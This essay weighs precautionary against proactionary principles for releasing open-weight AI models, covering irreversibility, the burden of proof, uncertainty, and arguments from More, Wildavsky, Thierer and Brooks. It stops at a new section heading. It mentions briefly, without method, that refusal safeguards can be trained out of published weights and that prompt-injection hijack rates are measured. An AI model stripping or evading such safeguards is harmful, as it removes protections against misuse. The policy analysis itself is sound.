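# Precautionary and proactionary principles in judging the open release of AI models

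## What the two principles say and why releasing model weights tests them

The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle are rival rules for deciding whether to allow a technology before anyone knows how much harm it will do. The precautionary principle grew out of environmental and health policy, where regulators had repeatedly waited for proof that a substance was dangerous and got it too late to prevent the damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos and lung disease as an example. The proactionary principle came from the philosopher Max More and other participants in a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. They thought precaution had become a bias against technical progress, and they wanted a rule that also considered the benefits lost by holding back. Both sides argued mostly about chemicals, crops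 and medicines. The open release of AI models raises the same dispute in a more difficult form, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

### What publication changes

Weights are numbers that capture what a model has learned in training (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026) and determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell customers access to the model's answers. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the file for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but most of their developers withhold the training code and data, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, uses the narrower term "open-weight" instead.

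Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its own copy, which will stop many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep it or post it elsewhere. A company can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it can never withdraw them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines that the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem.

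People can also run the model on their own machines or on rented ones, where by default the developer cannot see what they do with it, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Firms that specialise in hosting open models can still do some monitoring, since they know which models they are running, but this does not cover use on private computers.

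Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses. Ordinary customisation sometimes weakens these safeguards by accident. A would-be misuser may not need the skill to remove them, because someone who has done it can post the altered model for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that no existing method gives reliable assurance for models that anyone can tamper with and share. Because altered copies cross borders as easily as the originals, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing their misuse as a shared international interest.

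The same properties also produce the benefits of open release. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers who could never afford to train a large model can study the inner workings of one, and speakers of a language that no large company serves can adapt one to their language. Kapoor and colleagues add that open release gives people outside a handful of companies a say in what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model.

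Open models are no longer far behind the best closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that most of the capable open models are now Chinese, and that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute put the leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A rule for publishing weights therefore has to deal with abilities that were at the frontier about half a year earlier.

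### Rio, Wingspread and the parts of a precautionary rule

There are many precautionary principles, and two wordings dominate the literature. One is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted. Its Principle 15 says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures against them.

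The second wording came from a private meeting in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists gathered at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established every link between cause and effect. They placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". They also asked for an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action", a clause that their critics seldom quote.

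*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) follows the philosopher Neil Manson in dividing any version of the principle into a damage condition (how grave the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence there must be for it) and a remedy. The economist Alan Randall expresses the same structure with variables: if there is evidence stronger than *E* that an activity poses a threat more serious than *T*, we should respond with a remedy more potent than *R*. Lowering *E* or *T* makes the rule apply more often, while raising *R* makes it require a stronger remedy.

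On this scheme, Rio is mild in nearly every respect. It applies only to serious or irreversible damage, the remedy has to be worth its cost, and it does not oblige anyone to adopt that remedy. Turner and Hartzell observe that people who take no precautions comply with the Rio wording as long as they do not use scientific uncertainty as their excuse. Wingspread covers any harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and under it people should act. It does not specify what they should do or who should pay.

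The usual labels, weak and strong, follow from this. Under weak precaution, lack of proof is no excuse for inaction, while strong precaution requires people to take precautions without proof of harm, usually because the proponent of an activity has to show that it is safe. More instead counts a version as strong when it extends to harms that are neither serious nor irreversible. By that measure, a rule banning every technology with a conceivable path to catastrophe would count as weak, which seems wrong, so the division by evidence and duty is more useful here.

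Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the critics' objection as a dilemma. Critics say weak versions of the principle are true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking care. Strong versions, they say, are incoherent because regulation carries risks of its own, which is the root of Cass Sunstein's paralysis objection. The charge of triviality is weaker than it looks in the case of model weights. A developer who skips an affordable safety test because nobody has proved open models dangerous is giving the excuse that the Rio wording rules out.

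The remedy deserves more attention than it usually gets, because publishing a model's weights changes which remedies are available. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, and repairing the damage afterwards. A developer can abstain by keeping the weights private. To make harm less likely, the developer can open access in steps, as Z.AI did with its model GLM-5.3, or filter hazardous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues rate among the most durable defences available. Options for repair are limited because the developer cannot withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. The remaining option is to make the rest of the world less vulnerable, for instance by strengthening computer security or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

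### The burden of proof

Under the proactionary principle, people are free to develop and use a new technology unless those who want to restrict it can justify the restriction. More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) divides it into nine component principles, the first of which contradicts Wingspread: "The burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures."

The first dispute is over who has the burden of proof, and it arises before anyone examines a particular technology. The two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a developer's tests of a new model find nothing alarming, but some outside biologists suspect, without being able to demonstrate it, that a modified copy could help a criminal group make a pathogen. More's rule lets the developer publish because the biologists have not made their case, while the Wingspread rule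 requires the developer to wait because nobody has shown that publication is safe.

The contrast in More's text is starker than it needs to be. One formulation of precaution there would permit no new technology unless "we can scientifically prove that no harm" will result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the idea that precaution demands absolute certainty as a common misconception. The proponent has to show safety only up to some threshold, much as an opponent would otherwise have to show harm, and the argument is then about where to set the threshold. The burden can also be divided, so that objectors must present some evidence of serious harm before the proponent has to answer it.

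International law has not gone as far as the Wingspread Statement. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which examines states' duties to regulate AI, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution may help in interpreting a treaty but did not conclude that it shifts the burden of proof to the other party. The practice of some states, however, supports shifting it.

Who bears the burden of proof may decide more cases with AI models than with chemicals. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). If Krueger is right, a developer who must prove safety to a high standard will never succeed, while objectors who must prove harm will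 succeed only when a test happens to expose the danger. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tying a model's openness to its "demonstrated safety", which raises the same difficulty because someone has to decide what would count as a demonstration.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone finds out about a product's safety. People who must show that their product is safe have a reason to investigate it, while those whose product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to look. This is a reason to put at least part of the burden on developers, who are usually the only ones with full access to the model before release.

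### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Uncertain" covers several conditions, and the case for precaution differs between them. Decision theorists speak of risk when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. Under ignorance, the decision-maker cannot list all the possible outcomes.

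Some questions about a released model are questions of risk. For example, developers measure how often an attacker can hijack a new model by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* plots the share of such attacks that succeed within ten attempts. Testers can repeat the attack as often as they like, so they can measure how frequently it succeeds and use that figure in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

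Nobody can repeat a weapons programme in that way. Zhang recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That outcome is easy to describe, but no one could defend an estimate of its probability. Because Opus 4.6 was a closed model, Anthropic could still monitor its use and cut off a customer. A developer who publishes weights faces the same uncertainty without those controls.

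The best example of ignorance is what happens to a model after release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that later improvements can give a system abilities well beyond those its first safety tests revealed. A developer can foresee that somebody will build better tools around the model or train it on new data, but cannot list the abilities that will result, and an evaluation cannot test for an ability that no one has thought of. In its 2001 study of late responses to early warnings, the European Environment Agency called ignorance "the source of inevitable surprises" and found that regulators had neglected it even where they had assessed the recognised risks.

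Real decisions rarely fit neatly into one of these categories. People usually have a vague sense of which outcomes are more likely, which is too imprecise to use in a calculation but still informative. Releasing a model's weights tends to make the likelihoods harder to estimate. Tse and colleagues note that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled interface, because so much depends on whether the safeguards survive what outside users do to them.

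The choice is fairly easy at the extremes. For models too weak to be dangerous, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and few people on either side would defend doing so knowingly. The hard cases are the models in between, which would be useful to a great many people but which no one can show to be either harmless or dangerous. What should determine whether to release a model when the release is irreversible, its benefits are likely and its worst harm is uncertain?

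## The proactionary principle and the case for open release by default

A proactionary would let the developer publish a model unless someone who wants to prevent it can make the case for doing so. Max More named this position, but others had defended much of it since the 1970s, mostly when arguing about technologies that people could modify or switch off if they went wrong. Several of these earlier defenders made an exception for disasters too large to learn from. It is less clear whether publishing a capable model's weights falls under that exception, and More's own text supports either answer.

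### From a 2004 summit to ten components

The Extropy Institute held its Vital Progress Summit in 2004, when disputes over new technology were largely about biotechnology. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, the social epistemologist Steve Fuller (2014) describes More's principle as a response to an interim report from President George W. Bush's bioethics council. The report had urged scientists to lower their ambitions for human enhancement and recommended suspending federal funding for stem-cell research. Many of the people who would have run the risks of an enhancement or experimental treatment also hoped to benefit from it, and a presumption of freedom is easiest to defend in such cases. It is harder to defend for the open release of AI models, because the victims of misuse have no part in the decision to publish the model.

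The first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* had seven components. Version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005, lists ten but gives the total as nine. The revision More posted in November 2005 also lists ten and gives the total correctly, but it merges triage into prioritisation and adds a component on letting people with different values make their own trade-offs. The table follows version 1.2.

| Component | What decision-makers should do |
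|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Put the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions |
| Objectivity | Use explicit forecasting methods, disinterested experts and audits, and disclose the procedure |
| Comprehensiveness | Consider all reasonable alternatives, including no action, and count lost opportunities and follow-on effects |
| Openness | Take into account everyone the decision might affect, and hear from them |
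| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary |
| Triage | Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones |
| Symmetrical treatment | Judge technological risks on the same basis as natural risks |
| Proportionality | Consider restrictions only if harm is both significantly probable and severe, and keep them in proportion |
| Prioritisation | Among measures against side effects, favour those against immediate, more certain and irreversible harms |
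| Renewal | Set a trigger for revisiting the decision once conditions may have changed |

Much of this is standard risk assessment, and a supporter of precaution could accept objectivity, openness and renewal without compromising their position. More differs from the Wingspread participants on the burden of proof, triage and proportionality, which together determine how much evidence of danger is needed to justify a restriction. The proactionary principle has had little official uptake. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, found that no official policy cited it, whereas the precautionary principle had been in international environmental policy since the 1980s.

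### Six charges against precaution

*The Proactionary Principle* makes six criticisms of the precautionary principle, four of which concern how its adherents weigh risks. More argues that they imagine a new technology at its worst while assuming that doing without it will have no disastrous consequences. They draw attention away from established dangers such as infection and hunger. They treat restrictions as harmless, although rules that hamper economic activity also lower living standards and therefore health. They also hold human inventions to a stricter standard than nature. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that nearly all of people's exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones, while the public fears synthetic ones.

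More's other two charges are about fairness. The first is that shifting the burden of proof is illegitimate because it casts innovators as reckless before anyone has examined the evidence. The second is that precaution conflicts with the common law, under which people pay for injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More compares a precautionary ban to a preliminary injunction that no court has issued, with nobody taking responsibility for any harm it does.

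A defender of precaution can accept most of the accounting charges and do the accounting properly. When More quotes the Wingspread rule, he leaves out its call to examine alternatives, "including no action", and then asks for the same thing in the same three words under comprehensiveness. The charge that restrictions can be harmful is more serious, because it leads to the paralysis objection. The complaint about the burden of proof is partly circular. Shifting a burden is illegitimate only if it already belonged to the other side, and More supports that only with the general value of freedom to innovate, which doesn't tell us how to treat an innovation whose worst effects fall on strangers.

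More's appeal to common law has become more relevant with AI. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, describes regulation before release as "anemic" and expects tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, to govern most of the development and release of foundation models until that changes. More's preferred system is therefore roughly the current default. Whether it works for published weights depends on whether liability still works once a file has spread, and Fuller's version of the principle raises the same problem.

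### Learning from error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had supplied the theory behind this outlook a quarter of a century earlier. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter dated 1 April 1979, responded to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor a few days before. Wildavsky maintained that the accident, which leaked radioactive gas, did not refute his earlier article's argument that refusing all risk is the greatest risk. He argued that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, and that a rule permitting no trial without a guarantee against error would have stopped the steam engine as well as nuclear power. The first versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and it becomes safe as users discover faults and later builders remove them. Research alone could not satisfy the rule either, because proving that no harm will occur means excluding an endless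 list of hypothetical dangers.

The letter contrasts anticipation, which tries to prevent harms, with resilience, the capacity to recover from harms that nobody prevented. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, people can anticipate well only if they know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and that a remedy exists which won't make things worse. They rarely know all of this. Resilience depends far less on prediction, but it needs resources that help against many different shocks, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and competent organisations. For AI, this would mean preparing hospitals to cope with unfamiliar infections and software teams to fix security flaws quickly, instead of trying to guess what every future user of a model might do with it.

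This is a strong argument wherever prediction is poor, and section 1's examples of ignorance suggest that prediction is very poor for modified models. But Wildavsky never proposed to rely on resilience alone. The letter calls for a balance and says that even a policy of resilience would guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky's later book developing the theory, *Searching for Safety*, also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually the better strategy.

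Wildavsky also wanted people to spread their risks. The letter favours a mix of energy sources so that no single failure would be crippling, and Wildavsky would even have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. The same reasoning counts against depending on three or four closed AI models, and also against deriving many products from one open model, since those products may all inherit the same hidden flaw.

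In The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly adds a reason why testing before release can't replace experience. Kelly argues that the worst problems of a technology are usually second-order effects, which appear only when nearly everyone has it. Early testers of cars worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but they could not have observed traffic jams, long commutes or the accumulated effect of exhaust fumes, because a few cars don't produce these. Kelly reduces More's ten components to five "pro-actions": anticipate with every available method, keep assessing the technology for as long as it exists, rank the risks (including natural ones), compensate harm quickly, and redirect a harmful technology to a better use instead of banning it. For example, Kelly would stop the use of DDT on fields and use it in homes against malaria.

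Published weights suit parts of this scheme well. One of Kelly's questions for the anticipation stage is "what happens if everyone has this for free?", which is what an open release brings about. Continuous assessment is harder, since the developer can't see what people do with private copies, and users hide the harmful uses. Redirection is harder still, because nobody can reassign a downloaded model from writing malicious code to checking software for faults the way a government that controls spraying can move DDT from crops to houses. The developer can, however, encourage people to use the model for checking software.

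### Permissionless innovation and its exceptions

More's principle has had less influence on technology policy than the related idea of permissionless innovation. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016), first published in 2014 by the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default and address problems if they develop. The reason is again that people learn from experience. Thierer writes that someone who plans for every worst case will never see the best case come about. He presents permission by default as a starting point, not an absolute rule, and says that a rigorous benefit-cost analysis could justify precaution in a particular case.

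Thierer added a section on when precaution makes sense to the second edition because readers of the first kept asking about it. In that section, he proposes applying a light version of precaution to threats of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm. A table there adds a fifth condition, that the harm be highly probable. In 2025 Thierer repeated all five conditions, joined with "and", in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*.

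The extra condition makes a large difference to model weights. A model that could plausibly help a small group cause an epidemic is a candidate for precaution on the shorter list, because the harm would be physical, catastrophic and, for those who died, irreversible, and it could come soon after release. The longer list also requires somebody to show that such an attack is likely. Thierer's own examples of justified restriction favour the shorter list. He accepts government restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas, even though any given buyer would be unlikely to commit mass murder. Those restrictions make sense because there would be many buyers and one attacker among them would be enough. The same reasoning applies to model weights that anyone can download.

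In *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, Thierer (2024) applied the default to open models, arguing that the US government should direct AI policy at harmful uses and the people responsible for them rather than at the underlying models, and should favour neither open nor closed systems. Thierer acknowledged in passing that constraining what people do with an open model after release is a significant challenge. This concession is important because a policy that regulates uses needs some way of finding the users.

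### Risk-taking with compensation

Fuller and the legal scholar Veronika Lipinska took up More's principle from the left in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). David and Meredith note in their review that the book rejects market versions of the proactionary outlook and adds mechanisms for equity and justice, so that everyone would have an equal right to enhancement. In one proposal, called "hedgenomics", people who share a genetic condition would pool their resources. The reviewers doubt that citizens have anything like equal information about the risks they would be taking.

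In the essay on the welfare state, Fuller draws on the same ideas to describe a state that would encourage people to take risks comparable to those their ancestors took, while monitoring the consequences better, publicising them, and compensating the people harmed. Fuller compares humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably" and learns from each loss how to place the next bet. Fuller's *The Proactionary Principle* describes vetted volunteers who would contract to take part in unusually risky experiments at sea, on condition that all results, good or bad, become public. *A Response to Michael Crow* (Fuller, 2015) repeats that harms along the way "require recognition and compensation".

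This is the most demanding version of the proactionary idea, and arguably the fairest, because it includes what society owes to the people who lose out. Releasing model weights would be hard to justify on its terms. The people at risk have not volunteered, and many harms would never become public, since fraudsters don't report which model wrote their messages. The principle also rules out any release that could cause harm from which society couldn't recover.

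Compensation becomes difficult well before that point. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the possible harm was even larger. The article proposes punitive damages as a remedy. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would also give them a reason to monitor one another. Either scheme might improve the incentives of large companies within reach of a court, but would do little about small developers with few assets or foreign developers, and most of the capable open models now come from China. It may also be impossible to establish which of thousands of altered copies the attacker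 used.

Fuller also argues that precaution places too much trust in today's science. Curry (2013), in *Proactionary principle*, quotes Fuller's quip that a climate model predicting the end of the world in half a century will itself be obsolete within half that time. Forecasts of what AI systems will do have also aged quickly. But safety evaluations rely on today's science too, and a finding that a set of weights is harmless may not hold once people build better tools around it. The argument is therefore a reason to treat both predictions of harm and findings of harmlessness as tentative.

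### The case for open weights

Ben Brooks makes the fullest recent case for open release by default in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model, GPT-OSS, two days before its more capable closed model, GPT-5. Meta had delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns. Brooks saw the companies converging on an unspoken rule that the best models stay closed and only weaker ones are released openly. Both companies justified this gap by pointing to uncertain risks. Brooks thinks that under such uncertainty governments should instead permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

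The article gives three reasons. First, model safeguards are one layer of defence among many, since banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software, and laboratories can control the materials for weapons. Second, liability and licensing rules burden open developers more than closed ones, because a company that controls its model can comply more easily than one that has given it away. Third, if AI becomes indispensable and only a few firms have the best systems, everyone else will have to rent what they depend on, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism". To show how much experimentation openness allows, the article counts over 160,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's open Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

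The most original part is Brooks's argument that a restriction should rest on evidence that meets a minimum threshold of confidence, because risk is a product of the probability of harm, its size, and "the confidence of those estimates". This rule is questionable when people apply it to a single calculation. Suppose experts are sure that one release has a 1 per cent chance of causing some disaster. For another release they have poor evidence, and think the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent. The average chance is 1 per cent in both cases, so the expected loss is the same. Multiplying the second loss by a confidence factor of one half would halve its importance merely because the evidence is poor. The average already takes the uncertainty into account, so the discount counts it twice and understates the risk. Wildavsky complains in a letter of the opposite error, in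 which analysts work out a risk and then add caution on top, and so count their aversion to risk twice.

Brooks's threshold has two better justifications. Low-confidence estimates of disaster may be too high, because alarming claims attract attention, and governments that act on them may keep the restrictions long after the alarm has passed. These are reasons to distrust particular forecasts and to set expiry dates for restrictions. They apply equally to forecasts of digital feudalism, and More's insistence on objectivity would require judging both kinds of forecast by the same standard.

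Brooks concedes that open models "may be impossible to withdraw" once somebody discovers a dangerous ability, and would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their reasons for publishing. But the article's factual premise is now weaker. In August 2025 Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", whereas by February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that its latest model would help a state weapons programme. Brooks's rule sets a threshold of confidence, so its supporters must accept that the answer can change in either direction as the evidence does.

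Industry made a starker case for open release in July 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions on open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order among the reported options. On 24 July a group of companies responded with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights spread AI through the economy, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They add that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The companies ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

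Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, according to Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), and both stand to gain. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, whoever made the models, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Other signatories host open models, invest in start-ups that use them, or build products on them and would like to pay less for the models. The signatories also ask the government to expand access to computing power, which many of them sell. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asked whether the enthusiasm was genuine. Self-interest doesn't refute an argument, and some signatories, including OpenAI and Google, sell closed models that compete with open ones. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI also signed.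 But More's objectivity component calls for disinterested experts, and a letter from an industry to its potential regulator is not disinterested evidence.

The letter grants that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It then turns to the benefits for defenders without considering whether the difficulty of reversal should change when protections are applied. The phrase "demonstrated harms" is ambiguous. If it means harms that careful testing has shown to be possible, the letter agrees with Brooks, and a bad result could stop a release. If it means harms that have already happened, the evidence arrives after publication, when it is too late to keep the weights private. That may be tolerable for ordinary fraud, but for attacks that kill many people it means waiting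 until the first one has happened.

Supporters of open models often reply that open-source software faced the same fears. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that the Linux operating system runs over 96 per cent of the world's top million servers, and credits the practice of publishing code and letting communities find the bugs. The comparison holds for flaws that users want fixed. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, server owners install the repair because the hole endangers them. But an attacker doesn't see a model's ability to help with an attack as a flaw, and will keep using the old version.

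### The components applied to a release

Under More's proactionary principle, a developer must do quite a lot before releasing the weights of a very useful model that might, after modification, help someone cause a disaster. Objectivity requires structured forecasts, outside reviewers and someone to argue the opposite case. Comprehensiveness requires the developer to compare publication with alternatives, such as selling access, releasing a smaller model or opening access in steps, and to estimate follow-on effects, including the effects of other people's modifications. Openness extends the inquiry to everyone the release might affect, many of whom are not customers. A company that uploaded its weights after a short internal test would violate the proactionary principle as much as the precautionary one.

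After that inquiry, the principle leans towards release. Its triage rule ranks known and proven threats above hypothetical ones, so deceptive content comes before engineered disease, however much worse the disease would be. More argues that money and effort spent on speculative dangers are not available for real ones. This is persuasive for a health budget but less persuasive for a decision not to upload a file, which takes hardly any money away from fighting infection. Withholding a model does mean losing its benefits, but the principle already counts that loss under comprehensiveness.

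Symmetrical treatment, which judges technological and natural risks by the same standard, is more even-handed. It would stop a government from fearing a small risk from AI while neglecting a larger natural one, and it would count any lives a model might save from natural disease. It also gives an engineered epidemic the same weight as a natural one of equal size and probability, so the novelty of the danger is no reason to dismiss it.

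Proportionality is the component of the proactionary principle that most favours publication. It permits restrictions only if the potential impact has "both significant probability and severity", so a sufficiently improbable harm can't justify a restriction, however severe it is. If one release had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing ten million deaths and another had an even chance of causing a thousand, the expected tolls would be 10,000 and 500 deaths. Yet if one in a thousand doesn't count as significant, proportionality would allow a restriction on the second release and forbid it on the first. This conflicts with the principle's opening statement, which favours measures proportionate to "the probability and magnitude of impacts" and so seems to weigh the two together.

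Much then depends on how people estimate the probability. *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023) criticised an essay by More that listed conditions which must all hold before AI could destroy humanity. Multiplying the probabilities of such conditions quickly gives a small number. Eight independent conditions at 50 per cent each give about 0.4 per cent. Wood replied that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, so their probabilities add up. Four independent routes at 1 per cent each give nearly 4 per cent, about ten times as much. In the comments, More agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks, but defended the narrower method for the single scenario in the essay. A released model can cause harm in many ways and through many users, so the probabilities of those harms should be added.

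The prioritisation component does not settle how to rank a threat that is both irreversible and uncertain. It ranks "irreversible or persistent impacts" above transient ones, which matters for publishing weights because few decisions are as persistent. But the same clause also ranks more certain threats above less certain ones, and the component before it favours immediate threats over distant ones. More's priorities also apply when people are choosing among measures against side effects, after they have used proportionality to determine whether they may consider a restriction at all. They can therefore rule out a restriction because a catastrophe is improbable, before they consider that it would be irreversible.

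We should also distinguish an irreversible release from irreversible harm. A weak model's weights will stay public permanently and hurt nobody. A strong model may lead to thefts, which insurers can compensate, or to deaths, which are irreversible. Under More's principle of proportionality, decision-makers should discount an impact by how feasible it is to adapt to it. That is reasonable for the thefts, but for the worst outcomes the discount should be close to zero, which More's wording allows.

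Renewal is the component of the proactionary principle that fits open release worst. It calls for decision-makers to set a trigger for revisiting the decision, but after a model is published, a review can change only the policy for the next one.

This difficulty also affects "learning by acting", the idea with which More's text closes. People learn from an error only if they notice it, survive it and can still change course. Wood distinguishes between local failures, from which societies grow wiser, and failures that threaten global ruin. Experts have sometimes misjudged how close they were to the second kind. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*. Unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers learned from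 the error, but other people suffered the harm, which was limited only because the blast was two and a half times the expected size, not more, and took place in a remote part of the Pacific.

### What a proactionary can answer

More denies that the proactionary principle is reckless. More (2006) wrote that it is "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution" and that even when a technology should go ahead, there are better and worse ways to test it and plan for contingencies. In the exchange with Wood, More pointed to measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing, and called for holding creators and users accountable through liability, product recall and insurance. More objected mainly to a central AI regulator, arguing that such agencies follow their own incentives and that industries tend to capture them, and gave US nuclear regulation as the example.

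This narrows the disagreement, but it also exposes a gap in the modern case for open weights. More's list includes product recall, which is impossible for a published file. It also includes liability, but Brooks opposes many of the bills that would extend developers' liability to misuse by third parties. More's system lets innovators act first because they pay for harm afterwards. A policy that lets developers publish by default and also shields them from liability for foreseeable misuse of the weights keeps the first part of that arrangement without the second.

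A better reply applies Wildavsky's idea of learning from error to the whole series of releases rather than to each one. No one can take back a release, but each open model is usually only somewhat more capable than the last. If each step is small, a mistake about one model should produce a limited harm that warns people before the next. The leading open models also trail the closed frontier by some months, so by the time an ability becomes freely available, the world has already had some experience of it in models that companies could monitor and correct. This reasoning holds as long as the harm grows gradually. Some abilities might be useless to an attacker until they pass a threshold, and then be sufficient for a catastrophe. These would give little warning, and nobody can say with confidence whether the dangerous abilities are of that kind.

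Proactionaries can add that restrictions may be irreversible as well. Thierer quotes the founding researcher of Fast.AI, a nonprofit group that works to widen access to AI, who warned that the effects of regulating open models "may turn out to be impossible to undo", because the firms it favoured would become entrenched. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 panel, reports More's argument that preventing AI development would require enough central control to threaten human freedom, and that delay means people die of ageing whom advanced AI might have saved. These arguments are strong against a permanent licensing regime or a worldwide ban, but much weaker against a developer's decision to keep a particular model private temporarily, because that decision entrenches nobody's legal privileges and the developer can quickly reverse it.

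Another argument for open release is that a developer who holds back may achieve little if a rival is about to publish an equivalent model. Kelly argues that bans mostly move a technology elsewhere, and Thierer's 2024 comments give an example from AI. Less than two months after Meta released its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi published an open model two and a half times as large. The argument's strength depends on how close the rival is, and it doesn't justify release by the leading open developer, because no other open developer is ahead of it.

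The best proactionary position is that developers should release models openly by default, test them before release, and be held responsible for foreseeable harm. Models that could cause a loss from which people could not recover would be an exception to open release. Each part of this position has support in More, Wildavsky, Thierer or Brooks. It also resembles a moderate version of precaution, which fits Holbrook and Briggle's argument that the two principles differ less in policy-making than they first appear to. The remaining dispute is about how probable an unrecoverable loss must be before the exception applies, and who bears the burden of proof.

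The exception also changes what proactionaries should want before a release. Someone has to identify the dangerous models in advance, which takes the kind of anticipation that Wildavsky and Kelly distrusted. Offering a model as a service first is a way of learning by acting that fits their theory better than immediate publication does. Many people can use the model for real work while the developer watches what goes wrong and can still correct or withdraw it. Some of Kelly's second-order effects would show up at that stage, but not those that come from modified copies, because customers of a service cannot alter the weights as they please.

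## Sunstein's argument that strong precaution forbids every choice

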